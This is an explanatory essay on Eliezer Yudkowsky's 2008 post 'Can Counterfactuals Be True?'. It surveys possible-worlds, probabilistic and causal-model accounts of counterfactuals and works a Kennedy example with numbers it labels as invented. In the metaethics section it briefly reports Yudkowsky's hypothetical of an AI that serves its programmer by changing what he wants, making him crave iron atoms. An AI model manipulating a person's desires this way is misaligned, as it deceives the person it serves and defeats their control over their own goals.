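# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Can Counterfactuals Be True?" (2008)

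## How can a claim about what never happened be true?

In "Can Counterfactuals Be True?", a short essay published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 24 July 2008, the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. People argue over these claims as if one side had to be right, even though the event in question never took place. Yudkowsky answers that a counterfactual is a claim about the output of a fixed computation over the actual world, so facts about the actual world make it true or false. For the computation, he refers readers to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose models of cause and effect include a rule for changing one event and working out what follows.

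The essay belongs to the Metaethics Sequence, a series of posts from the summer of 2008 in which Yudkowsky worked towards an account of what moral claims mean. It follows up his "Probability is Subjectively Objective", from earlier the same month. There he argued that a probability is a state of partial information in somebody's mind, but that nobody can improve the odds on a lottery ticket by thinking differently about it. The calculation happens in a brain but is about lottery balls, not the brain, so wishing does not change the result. Counterfactuals raise the same worry more sharply, because the events they describe exist only in imagination. In the next day's post, "Math is Subjunctively Objective", Yudkowsky applied counterfactuals to arithmetic, claiming that two and three would make five even if people believed otherwise.

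### The two Oswald sentences

Yudkowsky opens with a pair of sentences long familiar to philosophers. In their usual short form they run:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

The two concern the same past event and differ in tense (Mackay 2019), yet most people accept the first and reject the second.

The first is an indicative conditional, a claim about what is true if some supposition is in fact correct. The supposition, or "if" part, is the antecedent, and what follows from it is the consequent. We know that somebody killed Kennedy in 1963, so if Oswald didn't do it, someone else did.

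To evaluate the second sentence, Yudkowsky has the reader imagine the situation in 1963 without Oswald, then work out what would follow under the laws we think govern the world. In that case, nobody shoots Kennedy. Someone who believes in a conspiracy with a second gunman ready will conclude that Kennedy is still shot, and will accept the sentence. This method leaves open whether Kennedy dies, whereas we evaluate the first sentence by taking his death as given and looking for a different killer.

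The wording doesn't always show which exercise a speaker has in mind. The entry *Counterfactuals* (2019) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on an observation by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. Suppose the FBI had narrowed the suspects to Oswald and Jones, questioned both, and arrested Oswald. Asked why she had brought Jones in, the director might answer that if Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones. Her answer has the grammar of the second sentence, but it sounds right because she is reporting where the evidence pointed at the time. If we hear it as a claim about what would have happened in Dallas, the same answer sounds false.

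Philosophers usually trace the pair to a 1970 paper by Ernest Adams, but his sentences were different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, he contrasted "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today" with "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, Kennedy is alive today". Adams called the counterfactual justified and the indicative unjustified, which reverses the verdicts on the usual pair. He didn't call either one true or false because he denied that conditionals could be true or false, so he would have answered no to Yudkowsky's question.

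### Why elementary logic does not help

Introductory logic treats "if" as the material conditional, which is false when the antecedent is true and the consequent is false, and true in every other case. In 1947 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why counterfactuals can't be read this way. Suppose a piece of butter was never heated to 150°F. "If I had heated this butter to 150°F, it would have melted" has a false antecedent, so the rule makes it true. For the same reason, the rule also makes "If I had heated this butter to 150°F, it would not have melted" true. Any conditional with a false antecedent is true under this rule, whatever its consequent. A few people still defend the material reading, including Silva (2023) in *Subjunctive Conditionals Are Material*, but he describes the consensus as firmly against him and gives this problem as one of the reasons.

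Goodman also found a harder problem, which is how to choose the facts that stay the same in the imagined case. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in an ordinary room. It depends on the oxygen, the dryness and the lack of wind, which the speaker assumes would stay the same. She can't keep every fact, though, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman proposed keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match. But he ended up defining these as the facts that would still have held if someone had struck it, which is another counterfactual.

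### The puzzle as Yudkowsky states it

Yudkowsky compares counterfactuals with a simple idea of truth from his earlier parable, in which a shepherd tallies his sheep with pebbles in a bucket. If there are three pebbles in the bucket and three sheep in the pasture, the bucket is "true", and one can check this by looking at both.

We can't check a counterfactual by observation, because nobody ever experiences the 1963 in which Oswald was absent. Yudkowsky asks what experiment could settle a disagreement about what would have happened in it, and none comes to mind. For "If gravity had stopped working three days ago, the Sun would have exploded", he remarks that there are not even alternate histories to provide a truth-value. He was probably thinking of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he had spent much of that spring defending. In that interpretation other histories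 do exist, but they all obey the same physics, so gravity fails in none of them.

Hardly anyone believes that "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, the Sun would have exploded" is as good as any other claim about what would have happened. But if the event is only imaginary, such claims may be merely subjective, and anyone could say anything. The puzzle is to explain what makes the claim about the Sun wrong.

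The problem Yudkowsky describes is that the alternative, in which Oswald doesn't shoot, does not exist. It would be just as absent from a world full of chance. He never argues from determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future, to the conclusion that Oswald was bound to shoot and there is no sense in asking what would have followed if he hadn't. If anything, chance makes the problem worse, as in a story by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that Hájek quotes in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and a thief runs off with it before they can see how it landed. One says heads and the other tails, and one of them is right, though they will never learn which. In a second version, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Here there is little temptation to think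 that either of them must be right.

### True at the closest worlds

Most philosophers who accept that counterfactuals can be true explain this with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. The best-known versions are Stalnaker's (1968) and David Lewis's (1973). On Stalnaker's version, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the world most similar to ours among those where A holds. Lewis doubted that there is always exactly one closest world. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, for example, both might have been French or both Italian, and neither world seems closer to ours. He instead required that some world with A and C be more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. On both versions, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is automatically true.

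The account uses closeness mainly because adding to a counterfactual's antecedent can change its truth-value. If I had struck this match, it would have lit; if I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have. If the first claim were about every possible striking of the match, it would cover the room without oxygen too, and the two claims could not both be true. They can both be true if the first is only about the nearest strikings, because the room without oxygen is further off. The account also explains the earlier examples. In the nearest worlds where someone heats the butter, the laws of physics still hold and it melts. In the nearest worlds where Oswald doesn't shoot, nobody else does, provided that nobody else in our world was waiting to. The account can even handle gravity failing, since a world with other laws is still a possible world.

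Philosophers have had more trouble saying what "close" means. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that if Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world where he presses it and a wire fails looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied with a ranking. It matters most to avoid large and widespread breaches of natural law, next to keep as much of space and time as possible exactly as it is in our world, and after that to avoid small local breaches. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. The failing wire requires a small breach and adds only rough resemblance, so the world with the war is closer. That gives the right verdict on Nixon, but Lewis had chosen the ranking to get such verdicts right. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt that it has any independent justification, and one of them, Paul Horwich, asked why people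 should have evolved such a "baroque" notion.

Despite all this, the possible-worlds account remains the standard view. Even the Australian philosopher Alan Hájek, who wants to replace it, calls it the orthodoxy in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025) and says he used to accept it.

### Probable, but neither true nor false

Edgington rejects the assumption that there is a truth to be found. In her address *Counterfactuals* (2008), she argues that a conditional is a judgement about the consequent under the supposition of the antecedent, and that the right measure of it is the conditional probability of the consequent given the antecedent. On her account, the two Oswald sentences express the same kind of judgement made from different standpoints. A person can be very confident now that someone else killed Kennedy, supposing that Oswald didn't, and can also think it was very unlikely,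 back in 1963, that someone else would kill him, supposing that Oswald didn't.

Her main reason comes from cases of ordinary uncertainty. In one example, 90% of the red balls in a bag have a black spot, and you did not pick a red ball. If you had, the chance that you would have got a spot is obviously 90%. But on Lewis's truth-condition, the counterfactual is true only if you get a spot in every one of the closest worlds where you pick a red ball. Since you clearly don't get one in all of them, you ought to be certain that the counterfactual is false, but nobody is certain of that.

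The same happens to a doctor who tells Fred that she is about 90% sure the operation will cure him. Fred declines it, nothing else changes, and she now says he would very likely have been cured. If Lewis is right, she should have gone from 90% confident to certain of the opposite merely because Fred declined. Assuming that the world is deterministic does not rescue the account. Even if the laws and the past fixed that you would not pick a red ball, they do not settle which one you would have picked if you had.

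Edgington asks whether God could know if you would have picked a spotted ball, and she thinks there is no such fact to know. Her view draws on a formal result that no proposition has a probability that always equals the conditional probability of C given A. She compares this to "most As are B", which nobody can restate in the form "most things are such-and-such". She admits that her view creates difficulties for logic. Logicians define a valid argument as one that preserves truth, and they explain complex sentences by the truth of their parts. Anyone who denies that conditionals can be true or false has to find another way to define validity and explain complex sentences.

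### Mostly false, but fit to say

Hájek holds that counterfactuals can be true or false, and accepts that most are false. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, a draft he has presented to philosophers for years, he argues that "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is false whenever tails is possible, however unlikely, because there is no particular way a chance process would have turned out.

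Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome isn't enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.999999, and that this is enough to make "it would land heads" true. If the coin were tossed 100 million times, the first toss would land heads, so would the second, and so on to the last. Every toss would therefore land heads. But the chance of that is 0.999999 raised to the power of 100 million, about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same standard the coin would *not* land heads every time. Raising the standard doesn't help, because for any threshold short of certainty, some number of tosses produces such a contradiction. One could avoid the contradiction by denying that "if A, then B" and "if A, then C" together imply "if A, then B and C", but that principle holds in both Stalnaker's and Lewis's logics, and giving it up seems a desperate measure.

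The conclusion applies to far more than coins. Quantum mechanics gives a person who jumps a minute chance of not coming down, so "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false too. Hájek makes exceptions where the antecedent guarantees the consequent, or where the consequent is itself about a probability. In the 2025 paper he turns this into a truth-condition, on which a counterfactual is true when the chance of C given A was exactly 1 at a time shortly, but not too shortly, before the time the antecedent concerns. To explain why people still say such things comfortably, he compares them to "France is hexagonal", which is strictly false but close enough to the truth for most purposes. "If you had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" is fit to assert because the chance of its falling was very close to 1.

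Philosophers have resisted in several ways. Karen Lewis holds that freak quantum outcomes are irrelevant in ordinary talk, and that the sentences are true in that setting. Others accept what Hájek calls "counterfactism", the view that there is a specific fact about how each toss that never took place would have gone. In *Contra counterfactism*, he asks whether there is an exact number of heads that would have come up in 1,000 imaginary tosses. Counterfactism looks like the least attractive reply to anyone who shares Yudkowsky's starting point, because it adds facts that nobody could ever observe.

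Hájek and Edgington are closer than their slogans suggest. Both measure counterfactuals by conditional chances, and both reject a threshold short of certainty. They disagree about the doctor example. Hájek can say that "he would have been cured" is false, while "it is 90% probable that he would have been cured" is true. Edgington replies that nobody hears two separate claims there, and that it sounds contradictory to deny the first outright and then assert the second. Her position seems stronger on this example, because "approximately true" suits the falling cup but is a strained description of a claim with a one in ten chance of being wrong.

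All of these philosophers still need to explain what to hold fixed. Edgington acknowledges that this was the problem of cotenability for Goodman, and that it is the problem of closeness for Lewis and of choosing a probability distribution for her. Her example shows how delicate the choice can be. A man's car breaks down on the way to the airport, and he tells the mechanic that if he had caught his plane he would be halfway to Paris. The mechanic, who has been listening to the radio, replies that the plane has crashed and that the man would be dead if he had caught it. The mechanic seems to be right, even though the crash was a rare accident that happened after the man missed his flight and that no one could have predicted when the car broke down.

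## Truth as the result of a fixed computation

Goodman, Lewis and Edgington each had to decide what stays the same in the imagined case. Yudkowsky has us write that decision into a procedure before we ask whether any counterfactual is true. He never sets the argument out formally, but it has roughly these steps:

1. Choose a procedure that takes the state of the actual world and returns an answer about what would have happened, and don't change it afterwards.
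2. Which answer it returns then depends only on the actual world.
3. So the claim that it returns a particular answer has an ordinary truth-condition, meaning a state of affairs that must obtain for the claim to be true.
4. To assert a counterfactual is to claim that the procedure returns a particular answer.
5. So counterfactuals can be true or false, depending on what the actual world is like.

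He concentrates on the first three steps and takes the fourth for granted.

### The die under the cup

Yudkowsky's example is a six-sided die under a cup, with the procedure "multiply by 7 and add 5". The procedure can return 12, 19, 26, 33, 40 or 47. If somebody points at the cup and says that the result is 26, the claim is true if the die shows 3 and false otherwise. There is no 26 under the cup, but anyone can check the claim by lifting the cup and doing the calculation. A listener can also reason backwards, because a person who sincerely says 26 and has calculated correctly must think that the die shows 3.

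If the procedure removes Oswald's bullet from the events of 1963 and works out what happens next, whether Kennedy lives depends on whether a second gunman was waiting. So a person who says that someone else would have shot Kennedy reveals a belief in a conspiracy. Yudkowsky adds that if he heard this from somebody he really trusted, he would believe in the conspiracy too and "anticipate accordingly". If investigators found the plotters, they would confirm the truth-condition of the counterfactual, which he thinks may be a better way to put it than "confirm that the counterfactual is true". This answers his question about what experiment could settle the matter, because all the evidence concerns what actually happened in 1963, and ordinary detective work could find it.

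But the inference to a conspiracy is weaker than the inference to a 3, because only one face of the die gives 26, while Kennedy could have died without Oswald in many ways. One commenter on the essay wondered whether five or fifty lone gunmen had been ready to kill Kennedy, and Oswald merely acted first. In that case, the counterfactual could be true without a conspiracy.

Yudkowsky also acknowledges that his account leaves mathematical truth unexplained. The announcement about the die is true partly because of the die and partly because (3 × 7) + 5 = 26, but he doesn't know where to look for the equation's truth-condition. He is confident that the equation is true, but less confident that "true" means the same thing here as it does for a bucket whose pebbles match the sheep. On his account, every counterfactual relies on a fact of this kind, since the procedure has to return a particular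 answer for a given state of the world. He therefore replaces a puzzle about events that never happened with a puzzle about mathematics, which is progress if we would have faced the second puzzle anyway.

In a 2012 discussion thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Math is Subjunctively Objective*, one reader preferred to treat arithmetic as a useful model and considered it meaningless to ask whether 2 + 3 = 5 is true. On that view, it is hard to see how there could be a truth about what the procedure returns, and the argument would fail at its third step.

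### Naive philosophical realism

Yudkowsky thinks that much of philosophy suffers from "naive philosophical realism", the belief that philosophical debates are about objects that simply exist, with their properties, "floating out there in the void". His main target is the possible-worlds account of counterfactuals. He says a chief sign of the mistake is that nobody could use the theory to write a program that computes the things it is about. He has never seen a camera that looks into nearby possible worlds, so an analysis in terms of them doesn't help him build an AI that can work out counterfactuals. He would accept a computation over nearby worlds if somebody first explained how to compute them. He asks that everything eventually lead back to the actual world and to logical truths about mathematical objects, "preferably finite ones".

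The charge fits Lewis, who believed that other possible worlds exist just as ours does. It fits less well for Stalnaker, who didn't believe this, and for most people who use the account, who don't think of possible worlds as places. The complaint about programming still applies to them, because a programmer can't follow the instruction "find the most similar world."

But the test is too strict as a test of which claims can be true. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet each program either stops or runs forever. So a claim can have a truth-value even when we have no general method of computing it. Yudkowsky's test is better suited to deciding which theories are useful to somebody building an AI, which was why he cared about the question.

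A commenter on the essay defended the philosophers on different grounds. The commenter argued that English speakers use counterfactuals all the time, and we can ask what the truth-conditions of these sentences are. The best theory might use Pearl's models, or it might use possible worlds ranked in some order. Either theory would leave open whether the sentences are ever true, or whether speakers commit themselves to something false whenever they use them. The commenter thought it "far from obvious" that the right theory would involve a computational procedure.

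This reply is strong because it addresses a step that Yudkowsky takes for granted. He shows that claims about a procedure's output can be true, but not that ordinary speakers are making such claims when they talk about Oswald. Hájek says that anyone studying this question must, as far as possible, interpret competent speakers as saying true things. He still concludes that most of their counterfactuals are false, so the commenter was right to leave that possibility open.

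### Does any procedure do?

Yudkowsky writes that any reasonable procedure for removing Oswald's bullet ought to leave Kennedy alive if there was no conspiracy. He imagines a reader seizing on the words "reasonable" and "ought", and replies that they don't matter, because any fixed procedure, "whether it is reasonable or not", will return an answer that depends on the world.

This is probably not enough to rule out the claim that the Sun would have exploded if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy. A procedure could return "the Sun exploded" if Kennedy won the 1960 election and "the Sun was fine" if he lost. This procedure is fixed, and its output depends on the actual world. Kennedy won, so by this procedure the claim about the Sun is true. To rule the procedure out, Yudkowsky still needs the word "reasonable".

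A commenter on the essay suggested a more serious rival, which is to remove Oswald's shot in whatever way changes history least overall, counting the years after 1963 as well as the years before. A great deal would have gone differently if Kennedy had lived, so the smallest change might be one in which somebody else kills him in much the same way, even if we have to imagine a conspiracy that never existed. Another commenter found it "really weird" to reason that because there was no conspiracy, there would have been one if Oswald hadn't fired.

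Suppose Ann uses the ordinary procedure and Bob uses this one. They agree on every fact about the actual 1963, including that Oswald acted alone and that no other gunman was waiting. Ann says that Kennedy would have lived, and Bob says that someone else would have shot him. On Yudkowsky's account they can both be right, and they disagree no more than two people who do different sums on the same die. Nor should we infer from Bob's words that he believes in a conspiracy. When Yudkowsky draws that sort of inference, he avoids this mistake by having his imagined speaker mention which "counterfactual construal" she is using, which people hardly ever do in conversation.

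So truth does become relative to the procedure, but not subjective in the way Yudkowsky was worried about, because once Ann has settled on a procedure she can't change its output by wishing. This relativity seems right for the FBI director's remark that it would have been Jones, which is true on one way of working it out and false on another. It seems less right for Ann and Bob. Most people would say that Bob has misunderstood the sentence, which is possible only if English speakers already share a procedure, at least roughly. The philosophers' defender was describing the work of finding out what they share, and Yudkowsky can't avoid that work by allowing any procedure at all.

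### The world, or somebody's model of it?

Yudkowsky also wavers over whether the procedure's input is the world or his beliefs about it. He first writes that the result of removing Oswald "depends entirely on the empirical state of the world". Later he praises Pearl for showing him how to compute a counterfactual "given only my beliefs about the actual world". A commenter who found the essay confusing concluded that a counterfactual depends directly on one's model of the world, not on the world. If that were the whole account, someone who wrongly believed in a second gunman would, oddly, be right that Kennedy would have died anyway.

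The die suggests a solution, and the commenter proposed a similar one. A player who can't see under the cup might guess that the die shows 3 and work out 26. She calculates from her belief, but her announcement is true only if the die shows 3. Similarly, we work out counterfactuals from our models because we have nothing else to work from, and we can then ask how likely the world is to match the model.

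The two cases still differ. In the die case, the procedure needs a number, which the die shows. Pearl's procedure needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule stating how each depends on its direct causes, and nobody can observe a causal model directly as they can the die. If the answer is to depend on the world, there must be some fact about which causal models are right. Philosophers who work with these models have tried to say what that fact is. According to the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow requires a model to have correct equations and to assign the true values to the variables that no equation determines. The second requirement involves only ordinary facts, such as whether Oswald had a rifle. The difficulty is saying what makes an equation correct without relying on what would have happened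 if one of its variables had been different.

### Apples, axioms and causes

Yudkowsky took up this difficulty in a December 2012 essay, *Mixed Reference*. He imagines a pile of two apples and a pile of three on a table, and says that if we multiplied the numbers in the two piles we would get six. There are only five apples on the table, so the six is not found there. The claim is not pure mathematics either, because eating one of the apples would make it false, which could not happen to a mathematical truth. It is about both the apples and multiplication. We pick out the apples as the things causing us to see apples, and we pick out multiplication by the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Yudkowsky calls the first physical reference and the second logical reference. He proposes that people will eventually be able to express everything meaningful as some combination of the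 two.

In 2008 Yudkowsky didn't know where to locate the truth of an equation. Now he can at least locate it in the axioms that fix what the numbers are, since an equation is true when it follows from them. He also no longer accepts just any procedure for evaluating a counterfactual. The evaluation now starts from the causal model of the actual universe and applies Pearl's surgery, which cuts a variable off from its causes and recomputes its effects.

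The essay's main claim about counterfactuals is that they get their truth from a causal model, which is itself true or false by comparison with the actual universe. This reverses a widely held view, in which a causal model goes beyond a list of correlations because it has implications about what would have happened, and the model is true if all those implications are. Yudkowsky gives a small model in which Kennedy's election leads to the Moon landing and to Oswald shooting him, but not to anybody else shooting him, since no secret society is watching Oswald, ready to send a replacement. The model implies that without Oswald nobody would have shot Kennedy. Yudkowsky argues that we can't use that implication to check the model, because there is no other universe to compare it with. He thinks people miss the counterfactual's dependence on the model because our brains carry out the surgery so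 quickly that its result feels like any other fact.

Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to compare a causal model directly with the universe. He argues that it must be possible, since otherwise counterfactuals could not be true or false. A sceptic could agree that counterfactuals depend on such a comparison, but deny that it is possible and conclude that they are neither true nor false. One commenter on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts these essays, has argued that causation is only a feature of our models and that reality is just a sequence of events. If that is right, the arrows in Yudkowsky's diagram don't correspond to anything in the universe.

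One of Yudkowsky's readers put the chance that someone else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald hadn't at about 10%, because many people have tried to kill presidents. Another considered offering a bet, but realised that he agreed with the estimate and didn't know how they would settle the bet anyway. Others suggested that the bettors could agree on a model that predicted assassinations well, remove Oswald from it and look at the result. That is probably the best anyone could do, but it might not be enough, because two models can fit the same records equally well and still give different results once Oswald is removed.

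Readers also asked why there should be exactly two kinds of reference. One pointed out that Yudkowsky could have written another essay called "Experiences: the Third Kind of Stuff" without contradicting anything he had argued. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky himself, replied that these two kinds are "crisp" and that no proposed third kind is. That is a reason to keep trying to do without a third kind, but it doesn't show that the attempt will succeed.

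### Going round in a circle

Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, doubts that anyone can explain counterfactuals without using them. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals* he treats them as tools that people construct, and asks why we don't construct crazy ones, such as that the world would explode if he published his post. He answers that somebody who reasoned like that would make bad decisions. But to judge this, we have to imagine how people with different methods would do in various possible situations, so we need to know which situations count as possible. We could consider only our own world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We reject that choice because people who relied on it would do badly, but that is another judgment about what would happen. Somebody who starts with a strange set of possibilities will use that set to assess the alternatives, and will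 nearly always conclude that it was the right one.

Leong doesn't think the circle is fatal. He points out that Yudkowsky himself has defended a kind of circular justification, and he thinks evolution shaped our sense of what is possible in a way that keeps it tied to reality. He admits he has struggled to turn this into a concrete theory.

Leong offered a prize to encourage replies, in *$1000 USD prize Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals*. One commenter linked to an elementary introduction to the subject, as if Pearl's method had already dealt with the problem. In response to answers of this sort, Leong said that people can leave the word "counterfactual" out of an explanation and still rely on the idea.

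The winner was the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022), who argued in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* that causality is real and that counterfactuals are questions we make up about it. The argument for real causality is that the basic laws of physics work equally well in either direction of time, yet disorder keeps increasing. That is what we would expect if the universe began in an orderly state and each moment produced the next. If the universe had started from its final state and run backwards, that state would have to be one of the very few that lead back to an orderly beginning.

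On this view, evolution avoided Leong's circle without anyone imagining anything. Enormous numbers of slightly different organisms lived in the actual world, and the ones that reasoned causally left more descendants. tailcalled concedes that the circle may return once we say that they left more descendants *because* they reasoned causally. Martín Soto, a commenter, objected to the post's related argument that an AI program does better if it chooses by causal effects. He thought that anyone judging one decision theory to be better than another must already be using a decision theory.

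The circularity Leong describes weakens Yudkowsky's account less than it may seem to, because it concerns how we justify choosing one procedure over another. A calculator can multiply by 7 and add 5 without any justification for the 7, and the result is still 26 when the die shows 3. Leong considers a reply like this and answers that we could manipulate the symbols without the concept of a counterfactual but would not understand what we were doing. Even if he is right, the output would be the same. But Yudkowsky can no longer hope to explain "reasonable" in terms that don't already involve counterfactuals, and he needs that word to deal with the exploding Sun.

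### What the argument did for the metaethics

Yudkowsky wanted to say about morality what he had said about the die, that a claim can be objective even though its subject matter is found nowhere in physics. He approached this through arithmetic the next day, in *Math is Subjunctively Objective*. He imagines a burst of neutrinos hitting his brain and making him picture two dots and three dots as six dots. He would then say that 2 + 3 = 6 and insist that this was true whatever anyone thought. An imaginary opponent concludes that 2 + 3 = 5 is a fact only in his head. Yudkowsky answers that when he imagines the accident he is still asking what 2 + 3 is, and his altered beliefs have no bearing on that. He grants that he has to use his present brain to work out the answer, since a rock could not do it. He adds that counting sheep, counting rocks and using a pocket calculator all give five, which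 suggests that they have something in common beyond anybody's opinion. When the opponent asks where this fact is, he says he does not know.

Two weeks later, in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he applied the idea to the word "right". The philosopher Toby Ord had asked whether, on Yudkowsky's view, "I should X" meant that the speaker would attempt X if fully informed. Yudkowsky said no and compared two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one calculator works out what 2 + 3 is, while the other works out what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. If "right" meant whatever we end up wanting, we would be like the second calculator. An AI built to give its programmer whatever he wants could do its job by changing what he wants. If he mildly wanted something scarce, the AI could make him crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and supply that instead.

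Yudkowsky holds that we are like the first calculator. "Right" stands for a fixed question, which includes items such as how to save one's people and how everyone can have more fun, and about a thousand more. The facts determine which actions answer it, and wanting an action doesn't make it right. As with the die, we don't need to find rightness among the atoms, because the actual world and the question together determine the answer.

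The problem of Ann and Bob is more serious for morality. Beings who had a different fixed question in mind would not be contradicting us when they called something "right", and Yudkowsky accepts this, describing his metaethics as objective but not universal. The moral question is also, he says, extremely complicated, and the people asking it can't print it out, whereas everybody can read the die's instruction, "multiply by 7 and add 5". So nobody could yet use his account to write a program that computes what is right, which counts against it by the test he had set for philosophers two weeks earlier.

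## Computing a counterfactual from a causal model

Yudkowsky's rough sketch of Pearl's method covers only surgery and the recalculation that follows. It leaves out Pearl's first step, without which the Oswald example gives the wrong number.

Pearl's causal models have an equation for each variable we want to explain, such as whether Oswald shoots. Background variables stand for everything else that makes a difference, and they have probabilities rather than equations. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the equations with := instead of an equals sign because they work in only one direction. The equation for cancer can include smoking as a cause without making cancer a cause of smoking.

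Pearl and Alexander Balke showed in 1994 how to answer counterfactual questions with such a model. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, give the three steps their usual names:

1. Abduction: use the evidence about what actually happened to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Action: perform surgery by deleting the equation for the variable in the antecedent and setting that variable to the imagined value. Pearl writes this as do(X = x).
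3. Prediction: solve the remaining equations, using the updated background variables.

This answers Goodman's question about which facts to keep. We keep the background variables and everything else that isn't an effect of the variable we change. The oxygen in the room stays because striking the match doesn't affect it, but we recompute whether the match lights. The method also agrees with Edgington's mechanic that the plane would still have crashed with the man aboard, since his absence had no influence on the crash.

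### The Kennedy example in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a conspiracy to kill Kennedy is 0.01. Oswald shoots with probability 0.5 if there is a conspiracy and 0.01 if there isn't, and a background variable for his state of mind settles which way he goes. The conspirators also have a backup gunman, who shoots exactly when there is a conspiracy and Oswald doesn't shoot. Neither man ever misses. That leaves four possibilities:

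| Conspiracy? | Does Oswald shoot? | Probability | Does anyone shoot Kennedy? | Would anyone shoot him if we stopped Oswald? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.005 | Yes, the backup | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.0099 | Yes | No |
| No | No | 0.9801 | No | No |

For the indicative sentence, we know that someone shot Kennedy and suppose that it wasn't Oswald. Only the second row fits, so the probability that someone else did it is 1.

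If we perform surgery without updating on any evidence, we stop Oswald in all four rows and add up the probabilities of the rows where someone still shoots Kennedy, which gives 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01. This is the right figure for somebody who plans to stop Oswald and knows nothing yet about what Oswald will do.

But we know that Oswald shot Kennedy, which leaves only the first and third rows, with a total probability of 0.0149. Someone else would have shot Kennedy only in the first row, so the probability that someone else would have done it if Oswald hadn't is 0.005 / 0.0149, or about 0.34. Oswald is fifty times more likely to shoot if there is a conspiracy, so learning that he shot raises the probability of a conspiracy from 1% to 34%. Learning that Kennedy was shot adds nothing, because Oswald never misses.

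*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a question like this needs all three steps. The evidence comes from a world where Oswald shot Kennedy, but the question is about a world where he didn't. Neither ordinary conditional probabilities nor surgery alone can express a probability that involves both worlds.

The 0.34 measures our uncertainty about the counterfactual, which is itself either true or false. When Oswald shoots, "someone else would have" is true if there is a conspiracy and false if there isn't. We are uncertain about the conspiracy in the same way that we are uncertain about the die under the cup.

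Yudkowsky ends the essay with two formulas. P(Kennedy_shot | Oswald_not) is the probability that Kennedy was shot, given that Oswald didn't shoot him. P(Oswald_not □→ Kennedy_shot), which uses Lewis's symbol for the counterfactual "if", is the probability that Kennedy would have been shot if Oswald hadn't shot him. Taken literally, the conditional probability in this model is 0.005 / 0.9851, or about 0.5%, because Kennedy is rarely shot when Oswald doesn't shoot him. Readers expect a high number, and a commenter on the essay was confused by this before realising that the formula must also condition on the reports that Kennedy was shot, which brings the probability to 1 or very near it.

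The same commenter tried to express the counterfactual as a conditional probability for someone who knows nothing after October 1963, but saw that this wouldn't work because what we learned later affects whether we believe in a conspiracy. Pearl's first step solves this problem. We keep what we learned about a conspiracy from the shooting, then remove the shooting. If P stands for our present beliefs, Yudkowsky's counterfactual formula comes to 0.34 in this model.

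### Surgery and the closest world

Yudkowsky presents Pearl's method as an alternative to talk of nearby possible worlds, but Sjölander treats deleting an equation as a way of modelling what Lewis called the closest possible world. On this reading, the closest world where Oswald doesn't shoot has the same background variables as ours and obeys the same equations, except the one for Oswald. Deleting that equation therefore supplies the computation over nearby worlds that Yudkowsky had asked for, and his contrast between Pearl and the philosophers is weaker than it sounds. The main remaining difference is that Lewis hoped to explain causes through counterfactuals, whereas Pearl has to start with the causes.

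Surgery also resembles Lewis's small breaches of natural law. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) calls it a "small miracle" because the usual causal law stops applying to one variable.

### Broken laws or a different past

One commenter on the essay imagined a determinist defending the exploding Sun by arguing that, if only the actual course of events was possible, any departure from it might have "blown open the fabric of time". She didn't find this a useful way to think, and Pearl's method shows what is wrong with it. Surgery on Oswald's action leaves the Sun unchanged because the Sun isn't an effect of that action.

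Pearl's method requires determinism. Once we fix the background variables, the equations have to determine every other variable, or the last step won't return a definite answer. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) quotes Pearl's view that counterfactual concepts can be defined only within this deterministic framework, which Pearl traces to the French mathematician Laplace.

Still, if the laws and the distant past together made Oswald shoot, a world where he doesn't shoot must differ from ours in its laws or its past. Lewis accepted a small breach of law. In a 2023 paper, Gallow tried to avoid both a breach of law and a different past. Suppose you turned down a bet. He wants to say that if you had taken it, no law would have been broken, and also that if you had taken it, the universe would have begun the same way.

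For Gallow, a counterfactual is true if some correct causal model yields it. One correct model has variables for your choice and for whether any law is broken, with no arrow between them, so changing your choice leaves the laws intact. Another has variables for your choice and the initial state of the universe, again with no arrow, so changing your choice leaves the initial state the same. But no correct model contains all three variables, because a correct model's variables must be free to take any combination of values, and the laws and the initial state together fix your choice. So we can't conclude that both the laws and the initial state would have been the same. Gallow thus gives up the principle for combining counterfactuals that Hájek's argument about the coin relied on.

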